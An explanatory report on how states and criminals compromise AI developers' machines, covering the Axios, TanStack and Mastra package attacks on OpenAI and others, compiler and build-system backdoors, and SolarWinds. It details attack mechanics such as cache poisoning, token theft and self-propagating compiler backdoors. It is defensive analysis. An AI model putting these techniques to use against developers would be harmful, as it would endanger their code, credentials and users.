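# State hacking of AI developers' machines: supply-chain malware, electromagnetic eavesdropping and practical protection

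## What is at risk on an AI developer's machine, and from whom

State hacking is computer intrusion by a government, or by people who work for one, for purposes that include stealing technology, damaging a rival's work, spying on people and raising money. AI developers have become a target because their computers give access to software and knowledge that governments want, and the largest AI companies have started to respond. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has recruited from the US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

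A developer machine is a laptop, workstation or automated build server on which people write, test or release AI software. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with something the machine's owner trusts, such as a piece of software, a component or an online service, and waits for the owner to install or use it. An attacker can also record the radio waves, sound and patterns of network traffic that a computer produces as it works, and sometimes reconstruct what it was doing from outside the machine.

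### One working day

Engineers at AI companies install packages for new projects, which are reusable pieces of software from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Few programmers read what they install, and one package often pulls in dozens more by people they have never heard of. Axios, a package that programs use to send requests over the web, has over 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. A package can run commands during installation with the same access to files that the engineer has, so installing one puts everything else on the laptop at risk.

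When an engineer logs in to the company's code store, cloud account and chat system, each login leaves a credential (a password, key or token that grants access) on her laptop. Session tokens are especially useful to a thief because they represent a completed login, so whoever copies one can usually skip both the password and the code from the engineer's phone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

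A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, runs commands and edits code on a developer's behalf. It needs a key to the model's online service and, to be of much use, access to much of the company's source code. The key itself is valuable to criminals, who can sell it or use it to run their own attacks at the owner's expense and under the owner's name. In one case that Anthropic investigated, the attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks. Other criminals offered fake installers for popular coding agents, including Claude Code. These installers collected every credential on the device.

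An engineer whose training run keeps failing might ask a chatbot for help and paste in part of an unpublished method. The conversation may reveal more than the code would, because she explains what she is trying and why. Research ideas are hard to confine in any case. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, lists hard drives, documents, messages, visible screens and researchers' heads as places where they are found, and notes that some of the most important could leak in an overheard phone call. Such ideas are valuable because, according to the report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

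In the afternoon she starts a training job. Her laptop sends instructions to a cluster of servers, which do the training and store the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. How easily an attacker could get from the laptop to the weights depends on what the company allows her credentials to do. Someone can also gain use of a model without copying its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the weights. A company can cancel a key, but a thief who has copied the weights can run the model on any suitable hardware for as long as they like.

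Before going home, the engineer releases a new version of the company's desktop app. A build server assembles the app and signs it with a code-signing certificate, which lets customers' computers recognise it as the company's genuine software. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that a thief with the certificate could sign malicious code and pass it off as the company's own. Source code and signing certificates also tend to be stored together. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes a separate incident a month later, in which malware on two employees' devices got into source-code repositories that also contained signing certificates for the company's apps.

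### What a state can do that a criminal usually cannot

Criminals need to profit from a break-in quickly. Anthropic described one break-in that went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. An intelligence service is funded even if a given operation yields nothing this year, so it can set up access now and leave it unused until it is needed.

States also buy or discover zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker and therefore unfixed, but this advantage is shrinking. Anthropic identified a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to search network equipment for flaws around the clock and in a month collected more than a dozen of what Anthropic calls "possible" zero-days. Some may not have been real zero-days, but in its own laboratory the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a security product. *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival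 Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three people at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model. They meant no harm, and the break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). It still suggests that people without a government behind them can now break into a leading AI laboratory.

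Governments have powers that come with law and territory, and better AI does not give these to criminals. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data or keep a request secret, tap the cables that cross its soil, and have customs officers open a parcel and alter the laptop inside. Criminals can imitate some of this, for instance by bribing an employee, but unlike a state's officers at home, they risk prison at each step.

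A state can also put people near the target. Being close matters most for listening to radio emissions, because the signal fades with distance. Constantin reported that Anthropic told investors people using false identities have applied to it for jobs, and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The charge does not establish that a state was behind the device, but it does show that walls and firewalls give little protection against someone with a staff pass.

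RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. A matching scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranks defences by which of these attackers they could be expected to stop.

### Four aims and where they lead

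Technology thieves first target whoever has the most advanced work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from an industry task force, lists as critical assets the strongest models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them and their outputs. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen idea can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. Smaller firms are targets too. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracked stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn how the product worked. Some copying requires no break-in. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend,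 2026) reports that US security agencies have accused China-based companies of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model on them.

Unlike a thief, who only needs to read files, a saboteur has to change something, such as training data, a shared package or the code on a build server, and will want the change to go unnoticed. Saboteurs therefore have more reason to target machines whose output other people rely on than machines that only hold secrets. Thiergart and colleagues see a motive for sabotage in states' desire to keep rivals from acquiring AI that can automate AI research. They call for different building protections depending on whether an organisation fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well.

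Surveillance targets people for what they know or whom they talk to, so a person can be a target without having a model on their computer. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Proofpoint linked to China. The hackers wrote to fewer than ten experts on AI policy, posing as real people, including a senior Anthropic employee. They tried to get the experts' email passwords or make them open infected files. Proofpoint took the choice of targets as a sign of interest in how the United States makes policy rather than in its technology, and the short, specific list fits that interpretation.

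A government that wants money does best by attacking many victims at once. North Korea, which has a long record of stealing cryptocurrency, is the best-known example. Google attributed the March 2026 poisoning of the Axios package to a North Korean group, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Poisoning such a popular package is a poor way to rob one particular laboratory but a very good way to collect whatever credentials its users have. OpenAI was among those hit, but it may well not have been specifically targeted. Attributing an attack to a country does not by itself settle the motive, and credentials stolen for money can later be used for espionage.

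### Malware, side channels and covert channels

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the machine's owner. The poisoned Axios versions, for example, carried a backdoor (a program that lets an outsider control the machine) that ran on Windows, macOS and Linux.

A side channel is a physical or statistical by-product of computing that reveals the data being processed. For example, a monitor cable radiates faintly as it carries the picture, and someone nearby with a suitable receiver may be able to rebuild part of that picture. Searching the computer will not uncover the attack, because the attacker has installed nothing on it.

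A covert channel is a hidden path by which malware deliberately sends data out. It matters mainly for air-gapped machines, which have no network connection to the outside. Malware on such a machine cannot upload a file, but it could read and write memory in a rhythm that produces a radio signal, and so slowly transmit the file to a receiver in the next room. People often confuse covert channels with side channels because both may involve radio. Keeping malware off the machine prevents a covert channel, but it does not stop the side-channel leak from the monitor cable.

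### Four kinds of target

An independent researcher typically uses one laptop for everything and has no security staff. Their unpublished work, correspondence and any access a laboratory has granted them as an outside collaborator are all at risk. The policy experts Proofpoint wrote about were in a similar position. A state interested in such a person can send them a convincing email with very little effort.

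Small companies have modest defences, yet they hold keys to other people's systems because they label data for larger firms, test models or resell access to them. By Anthropic's account, one Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the criminal had already taken working keys to several AI providers' models from one vendor. There is no obvious reason why a more patient state attacker could not do the same.

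A leading laboratory holds the weights and research that states most want, and spends far more on guarding them. Constantin reported that at Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the company's Superintelligence Lab. It is disputed how well the leading companies could withstand a state attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both companies sit at or just below SL3, a security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had put state attackers using new zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no developer of the most advanced models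 meets the standard of protecting against them. The report is better evidence than a rating from anonymous sources, because Anthropic was admitting something against its own interest.

An ordinary AI user has an account, a payment method and past conversations that can be very private. Most of the danger comes from criminals who take whatever they can get, such as the sellers of cut-price Claude access who installed a credential stealer on their customers' machines. A state's interest depends on who the user is. The Russian group that stole the drone software also tampered with hotel guest Wi-Fi, looking for Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The tampering also redirected other guests' traffic.

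### The kinds of evidence

Most of what the public knows about attacks on AI developers comes from investigated incidents. These investigations show what attackers did, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and the account usually comes from the victim or from a company that sells security. For example, OpenAI concluded that the thieves in the Axios case had probably not obtained its signing certificate, but outsiders cannot check this.

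Recovered malware and leaked documents prove that a tool or program existed. They seldom show how often anyone used it or against whom, and leaked documents go out of date. Government records can confirm that agencies took a threat seriously enough to spend money on it. But the agencies decide what to release, and they tend to release it decades later, when the equipment it describes is obsolete.

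Laboratory experiments are the main public source on radio emissions, sound and traffic patterns. Experimenters can measure exactly how much leaks and at what distance, but they choose the machine, the room and the receiver, and a successful experiment is not evidence that a spy has ever tried the attack. Expert estimates cover attacks that leave no public trace, but they are opinions, often from few people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and converted their yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale. Their workshop took place in May 2025, before AI systems could do much of the hacking that Anthropic has since described.

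## Investigated attacks on AI developers through software packages

Package attacks are probably the best-documented way into AI developers' machines. Anyone can download a package from a public registry, so several security companies often study the same malware within hours, and the registry records who published each version and when. Three attacks in 2026 left enough evidence to follow step by step. Malware from the Axios attack of March 31 and the TanStack attack of May 11 ran on OpenAI's systems. In the Mastra attack of June 17, attackers compromised a popular set of packages for building AI agents. Investigators attribute the Axios and Mastra attacks to North Korea, and the TanStack attack to a criminal group.

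### Axios: one deceived maintainer

The attack on Axios began about two weeks before the malware appeared, when attackers posing as the founder of a real company invited Jason Saayman, the project's lead maintainer, to a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Saayman's post-mortem. The workspace carried the company's branding and had channels for sharing LinkedIn posts, along with profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers, which Saayman presumes were fake. Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams video call in which several people seemed to take part. During the call, a notice appeared that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. Saayman installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams. It was a remote-access trojan (RAT), a type of backdoor, and it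 gave the attackers the credentials for Saayman's npm account.

Saayman had two-factor authentication switched on and at first could not explain how anyone had got in, according to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), an analysis from the monitoring company Datadog. A second factor protects the login, but it does much less once an attacker controls a computer on which the owner is already logged in.

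On March 30 the attackers published a package named plain-crypto-js, an imitation of the widely used crypto-js. At 00:21 UTC the next day they released Axios 1.14.1 from Saayman's account, and about 40 minutes later they released 0.30.4 for people still using the older series. They left the source code of 1.14.1 unchanged from the previous version and only added plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that Axios needs, although nothing in Axios used it.

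That was enough, because npm installs everything on the list and runs the installation scripts. The script in plain-crypto-js checked which operating system it was on and downloaded a matching backdoor. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so a developer who inspected the folder afterwards would have found no trace of it. The backdoor sent the attackers a list of the files in the user's main folders and checked for instructions every 60 seconds. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's analysis, explains that the attackers could also use the backdoor to browse the disk and run their own programs.

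Parts of the malware did not work. Tafani-Dereeper found that the Linux version crashed in the stripped-down environments where automated builds usually run, though only after sending its first list of files. The Windows version set itself to restart at every login but never launched its main program. The attackers could have fixed this by supplying a new copy at the next login. Tafani-Dereeper reports no such fault in the macOS version. Axios's 100 million weekly downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many computers the attackers could control.

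Outsiders noticed the bad versions at around 01:00 UTC, but removing them took more than two hours because the attackers controlled one of the project's most powerful accounts. They used it to delete the warnings that a security researcher posted on the project's page on GitHub, the site that hosts Axios's code. The first maintainer to respond could not lock out the stolen account, which had more permissions, but told users about the deleted warnings and contacted npm directly. According to Saayman's timeline, npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first had appeared.

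### Why OpenAI replaced a certificate it thought was safe

OpenAI signed its Mac apps, including ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the browser Atlas, in an automated job on GitHub's servers. On March 31 this job downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The job had access to OpenAI's code-signing certificate and the credentials for notarization, an approval from Apple that Macs check for before opening an app from outside the App Store.

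OpenAI traced the problem to two settings. The job referred to one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can be moved to different code. Using a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, would have kept new code out until someone at OpenAI decided to update. The job also had no minimum release age, a setting that blocks packages published too recently. Even a one-day minimum would have blocked a version that existed for three hours.

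OpenAI thought the certificate was probably safe because of when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". This reasoning is plausible, since malware cannot copy a file that has not arrived yet. But OpenAI did not publish the timings or say which operating system the job ran on. The operating system matters because the Linux version of the backdoor would probably have crashed there.

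OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, because fake OpenAI apps signed with it could have reached a great many people, while replacing it would cause Mac users only the limited inconvenience of having to update their apps. OpenAI had already stopped Apple from notarizing anything new under the old certificate, so Macs would by default block a fake app signed with it. This let OpenAI give users about a month to update, until May 8, before revoking the certificate completely, though it said it would move faster if it saw any misuse. It also reviewed everything notarized under the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

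### TanStack: malware from the project's own release job

TanStack is a family of free packages for building web applications. One of them has about 12.7 million downloads a week, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). The attacker used three weaknesses in the project's automation, which TanStack's *Postmortem* describes in detail, to make its release job publish malware. This did not require deceiving a maintainer or stealing a password.

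On May 10 the attacker copied the TanStack project on GitHub under a misleading name, and the next morning proposed a change to the original. Open-source projects routinely receive proposals from strangers, so GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. It did so for TanStack's main tests, but a separate job that measured the size of the finished packages fetched and ran the attacker's code without approval.

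TanStack's developers had foreseen some of the danger and given the measuring job read-only permission. The restriction did not cover the cache, a store of downloaded packages that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. The job that publishes TanStack's releases used the same cache, and the attacker's code placed tampered files there under the label that the release job would look up. Two minutes after GitHub had saved them, the attacker edited the proposal to remove its changes, closed it and deleted the branch that had held the code, so a maintainer who looked later would have seen an empty proposal.

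Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered cache and ran the attacker's code in it. TanStack publishes with a short-lived token that GitHub issues to the release job, rather than a permanent password. The token proves to npm that the upload comes from TanStack. The attacker's code searched the job's memory for this token and used it to upload 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, in two bursts about six minutes apart. The job's ordinary publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed.

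TanStack's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that npm received the malware under the project's genuine release identity. A provenance attestation (a signed record of where and how a package was built) would have pointed to the right project. Short-lived tokens solve the problem of stolen passwords, but they cannot help when the attacker's code is already running inside the job that receives them.

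An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack had no alarm of its own and attributes the quick discovery partly to luck. The attacker's code broke the tests, which drew attention, and researchers recognised its script for reading memory as a word-for-word copy of one from a 2025 attack. Removing the packages took longer because npm does not let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark the versions as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install them in the meantime.

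The *Postmortem* is candid about mistakes, but TanStack wrote it on the day of the attack. It names two different people as the discoverer. More importantly, it leaves open whether the measuring job used GitHub's caching tool at all, and the whole explanation depends on that step. The explanation is probably right, because the recorded time of the cache entry fits it well.

### Two laptops at OpenAI and a worm

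The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote servers, and sent them out through the file-sharing network of Session, an encrypted messenger, so defenders had no attacker-run server to shut down. It was also a worm that spread itself by finding the other packages the victim maintained and republishing them with the same malware inside.

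A day later, NewMaxx summarised the counts of several security companies as at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI, including guardrails-ai and packages from the AI company Mistral. NewMaxx also describes a component that wiped data when a victim revoked the stolen token. Revoking tokens is normally one of the first steps after a theft, so victims who did this before disconnecting the infected machine could have triggered the wipe.

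The malware reached OpenAI source-code repositories through two employees' devices. OpenAI found that the attackers had taken "only limited credential material" from these repositories and no other code or information. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether this material included the signing certificates stored there. The company replaced the certificates, as it had done after the Axios attack, and gave Mac users until June 12 to update. It also cut off the affected devices, ended the employees' sessions, replaced every credential in the repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

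After the Axios attack, OpenAI started to introduce a minimum release age for packages across the company, along with checks on where new packages came from. Nearly six weeks later, the two devices still lacked these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. It is hard to call this negligence, since a company of OpenAI's size cannot change every computer at once. Other developers face the same delay, and most have fewer people to work on it.

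Investigators blame the criminal group TeamPCP, but the public evidence against it is fairly limited. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security firm Socket "suspects" the group of running the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, which had been running since April 29 and had apparently reached TanStack. TanStack names only GitHub accounts and could not tell whether one of them belonged to a real person.

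Larsen and colleagues report that the group had recently poisoned packages connected with LiteLLM, which programs use to reach the models of many AI companies, and had used stolen credentials for extortion. The aftermath of the TanStack attack is consistent with that history. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached another software company, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, records known use in ransomware campaigns. An attacker could do all of this without government backing. The TanStack attack was technically more elaborate than the attack on Axios, but TanStack notes that the attacker assembled it from published research.

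### Mastra: a clean package that turned bad

Mastra is a free framework for building AI agents. Its users tend to have access to valuable credentials. *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis from the security firm StepSecurity, lists keys to the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passwords for cloud services and databases, and tokens for GitHub and npm.

On June 16 the attackers published easy-day-js, a working copy of the popular date package dayjs, with no malware in it. About 18 hours later, at 01:01 UTC on June 17, they published a new version with a malicious installation script. Eleven minutes after that, they began republishing Mastra's packages, each with easy-day-js added to its list of required packages. The list allowed the harmless version or any compatible later one, and npm normally installs the latest. A reviewer who checked the version on the list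 would therefore have found clean code, even though new installations received the malware. Reviewing Mastra's public source code would not have revealed the attack either, because that code had not changed.

The script downloaded a second program, which set itself to restart at login on Windows, macOS and Linux. It gathered the user's browsing history, installed applications and running processes, and checked the browser for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* (Corneci, 2026) describes it as a wallet stealer. But Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*, which compares several companies' analyses, reports that the recovered program listed the wallets it found and that nobody saw it copy their contents. The difference matters little to a victim, because the program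 could also download and run any further code the attackers sent.

On some machines, Microsoft (2026) saw the operators switch from automatic collection to working by hand. They installed a separate backdoor, set Windows' built-in antivirus to ignore a system folder, and added a service that started with the computer and ran with the highest privileges. Microsoft describes these machines as "high-value targets" but does not name their owners.

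Investigators disagree about whose account the attackers used. Corneci, of the security firm Snyk, said it belonged to a former contributor, had been dormant since early 2025, and still had access because Mastra had never withdrawn it. According to Penligent's summary of Mastra's incident report, the account belonged to a current employee, who received a message from a hijacked LinkedIn account, joined a call and clicked on a suspicious link.

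Mastra is more likely to be right, because it knows who its employees are. Corneci relied on npm's publishing history, where a current employee can easily be missing from recent entries because Mastra normally releases its packages through an automated job. Deleting old accounts would have prevented the attack if Corneci were right, but not if Mastra is. In that case, the weakness was a setting that let anyone with a publishing token skip the two-factor check that Mastra required of its maintainers.

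Sources also disagree about the size and length of the attack. Mastra reported 116 malicious packages in 25 minutes, and Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* gives almost the same figures. Likhith counted more than 140 packages over 88 minutes, and JFrog, another security company, found 143. Much of the gap is probably because Mastra counted the packages published with one stolen token, while Likhith and JFrog looked for every poisoned package in the registry. Likhith's list gives the time of each release and continues until 02:39 UTC, so 88 minutes is the better measure of how long the attackers were active. It is unclear how they published the packages that Mastra's figure leaves out.

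Mastra says it learned of the attack at about 03:45 UTC, two and a half hours after it began. The company temporarily lost access to some of its own packages and took until almost 07:00 to remove or flag every malicious version it had found. Someone who installed a Mastra package that night could therefore have received a malicious version long after the attackers had stopped publishing them.

### How firmly the evidence points to North Korea

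Google uses the name UNC1069, and Microsoft the name Sapphire Sleet, for what Microsoft treats as overlapping activity by one group. In the Axios case, Larsen and colleagues start from the backdoor, which they consider a direct successor of one that Google had already linked to the group. Both versions request instructions in the same way, send the server the same unusual browser identifier, and store downloaded programs in the same folders. Someone had also connected to the attackers' server through a VPN relay (a computer that hides where a connection comes from) that the group had used before.

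Each of these clues could be misleading by itself, because unrelated customers can share a VPN relay and one group can copy or steal another's malware. But the clues are unlikely to implicate the same group by accident, so the most plausible alternative is that someone deliberately imitated it. Saayman also recognised the fake company and the staged call in Google's published description of this group's methods. An imitator could have read that description too, but would still have needed the right malware and relay.

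Microsoft's agreement about who attacked Axios adds little support for the attribution. Its post on Mastra attributes the earlier Axios attack to Sapphire Sleet in a single sentence, without giving evidence, and dates the attack to April instead of March 31.

Corneci had noticed that the Mastra attack strongly resembled the Axios attack but declined to name a culprit. Microsoft named one on June 19, with "high confidence", based on servers and methods that it had seen the group use in earlier campaigns. Readers can check part of the resemblance by comparing Google's analysis with Microsoft's. In both attacks, the Windows malware hid in a file with the same name, registered itself as a Microsoft update under the same false label and posed as the same obsolete version of Internet Explorer. But Google had published all of these details on the day of the Axios attack, so anyone could have copied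 them by June. The servers are stronger evidence, because an imitator would need control of machines that the group was using. However, outsiders depend largely on Microsoft for the history of those servers.

Together, this evidence makes a good case for North Korean involvement in both attacks, clearly better than the public case against TeamPCP. It does not show that anyone in the North Korean government chose these targets. Google says UNC1069 has a "nexus" with North Korea, a looser claim than Microsoft's "North Korean state actor".

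### What the attackers were after

Most of the activity investigators saw was aimed at making money. Larsen and colleagues call UNC1069 "financially motivated". Microsoft describes a group that mainly steals cryptocurrency but also targets technology and intellectual property related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains. Microsoft lists wallets and browsing history among the data the Mastra malware collected, and mentions nothing specific to AI, such as model files or training code.

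The attackers may have had no particular interest in AI, although Likhith calls Mastra an exceptionally valuable target because of the keys its users hold. Mastra connected the LinkedIn message to similar approaches that maintainers of other prominent projects had reported. If the attackers tried many maintainers, Mastra may have become a victim mainly because one of its employees clicked the link. With Axios, the attackers could hardly have avoided AI companies, because about 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Even Datadog, which analyzed the malware, acknowledged that the attack had affected several components it maintains.

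The number of AI developers who ran the malware is unknown. When TanStack wrote its *Postmortem*, it was still asking npm how many people had downloaded the bad versions. Larsen and colleagues estimated that hundreds of thousands of stolen credentials "could potentially be circulating" after the Axios attack and TeamPCP's attacks in the preceding weeks. Their estimate is a warning about scale rather than a count. OpenAI stands out partly because it published what had happened to it.

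### Break-ins that would have stayed private

OpenAI is also almost the only source on what happened inside OpenAI. It hired an outside forensics firm both times, but did not name the firm or publish its findings. In both cases it reported that it had "found no evidence" of access to user data or of harm to its intellectual property. Outsiders do not know what its logs could have shown, so they cannot judge how reassuring this is. After the TanStack attack, Grafana Labs named its investigators, the security company Mandiant, gave them access to its logs and quoted their conclusion that nobody had tampered with the code delivered to customers. That is better evidence than a company's own assurance, although Mandiant was still reporting only that it had found no evidence of tampering.

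Both of OpenAI's disclosures came with an update that Mac users had to install, so the company had to give some explanation. It would have been under much less pressure to disclose a break-in that required nothing from customers.

All three attacks were also conspicuous. The attackers put malware where anyone could download it, on a registry that security companies watch closely, and in quantities bound to attract attention. An attacker targeting a single laboratory could instead write code that stays inactive on every computer except the laboratory's, or spend months gaining the trust of a project's maintainers, as attackers did before planting a backdoor in the XZ Utils software. Such an attack might never appear in the statistics on malicious packages.

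The three cases are limited evidence about espionage. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators of the three attacks reported a theft of model weights or unpublished research. But researchers often detect this kind of attack within hours, so a government that wanted OpenAI's research would have good reason to avoid it. There would probably be few public cases of this kind whether such theft is rare or common. The campaign that Proofpoint linked to China looks much more like spying, because it targeted a short list of AI policy experts.

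Still, a spy could use the access these attackers gained. Malware that Google ties to North Korea ran in the job that signed OpenAI's Mac apps. After the Mastra attack, the operators sorted through the computers they had infected and went back to the valuable ones by hand. So far they seem to have been looking for cryptocurrency, but they could use the same procedure to find an AI laboratory's machines if their government asked for them.

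## Malware hidden in build systems, firmware and hardware

A more patient attacker than those behind the package attacks can hide malware in the tools that turn source code into working programs, in firmware (the software built into a device, which runs before or beneath the operating system) or in the hardware. In general, the lower the layer, the harder the malware is to find and remove.

### Thompson's compiler

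Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. Executables are very hard for people to read, so reviewers usually check the source code and assume that the executable does the same thing. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how an attacker could make that assumption false.

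Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra code and copy that too.

Thompson also needed a compiler to keep something after it was removed from the source. Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they use each version to compile the next. To add a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new executable recognizes \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each new version of the compiler still gets it from the one before.

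Thompson then used the same trick for a backdoor. When the altered compiler compiled Unix's login program, it made the program accept an extra password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed the code that did this. So Thompson added a second piece of code, which inserted both pieces into the result whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete both pieces from the source. Compiling the clean source with the tampered compiler still produces a tampered compiler, which adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.

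The attack can fail if programmers rewrite the compiler so heavily that the hidden code no longer recognises it. Wheeler argues in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) that this helps defenders less than it seems to, because an attacker can plant several pieces of code, each triggered by a different part of the compiler.

### Wheeler's reply

Diverse double-compiling is a test of whether a compiler matches its published source. Henry Spencer had outlined the idea in a short posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. To test compiler A, a developer needs the source code of A, the source code of its "parent" (the compiler that supposedly produced A) and a separate compiler T that there is good reason to trust. The developer then takes three steps:

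1. Compile the parent's source with T.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile A's source.
3. Compare the result with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) is the result of compiling source s with compiler X, the test checks whether A = c(s_A, c(s_P, T)), where s_A is A's source and s_P is the parent's.

The compiler from the first step will differ from the real parent, because T translates code in its own way. But it comes from the same source, so it should produce the same output. Wheeler compares this to a program that adds 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different executables, but both will print 4. If the real parent had inserted a backdoor into A, the final comparison would reveal a difference, unless T had introduced the same backdoor.

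T can be slow and can even contain malware, as long as nothing in it would change the result of this test. The developer also has to trust the computer that runs the test and the program that makes the comparison. T must interpret the parent's source as its programmers intended, and the parent must always produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler found that many organisations cannot begin the test because they have not recorded enough to rebuild their own compiler exactly.

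Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor. A successful test shows that the executable matches the source. Someone still has to read the source to check that it is harmless, but that is far easier than reading an executable.

The test also covers only the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Thompson's attack that uses strip, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished executables. The researchers used NixOS, a version of Linux built from a "seed" of about twenty ready-made programs, and replaced the seed's copy of strip with a tampered one. The build process compiled a new strip from clean source and then ran the old strip over it, as it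 does with almost every program. The old copy added the hidden code to the new one, which did the same at the next stage. Of the 3,791 command-line programs on an installation disk, 3,790 carried the code. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. Every program still built correctly, and all the NixOS tests that the researchers ran passed.

Diverse double-compiling would miss this, because the developer changes the compiler but uses the same tampered strip for both builds. Reproducible builds, in which independent people rebuild a program and check that they get an identical file, would also miss it if everyone started from the same seed. A better defence is to make the seed small enough for a person to read. GNU Guix, another version of Linux, builds its compilers starting from a 357-byte program. This leaves much less ready-made software to tamper with, although the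 firmware of the computer doing the building could still be compromised.

Malka and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get a tampered program into the seed, which is probably the hardest part. Their experiment is good evidence that the malware would spread from there, but it does little to show that anyone could put it there.

### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during the build

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor their networks. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate the attack, describes malware on a server that built Orion. The malware checked every second for a running build of Orion. When it found one, it replaced one source file with a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build ended. Developers who read the source before or after the build would have seen nothing unusual, and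 customers received the backdoor in an official update.

The attackers took care not to break the build, because a failure would have made developers investigate. Their malware replaced the file only if it was exactly the version they expected, and the added code turned off compiler warnings that might have drawn attention to it.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first suspicious activity to September 2019. The attackers apparently practised in October by making harmless changes to Orion. They began inserting the backdoor on February 20, 2020, and removed their malware from the company's systems in June. SolarWinds learned of the attack only on December 12. It had earlier investigated two customer complaints that it now thinks may have been related to the attack, one of them with two outside security companies, but had not found the cause.

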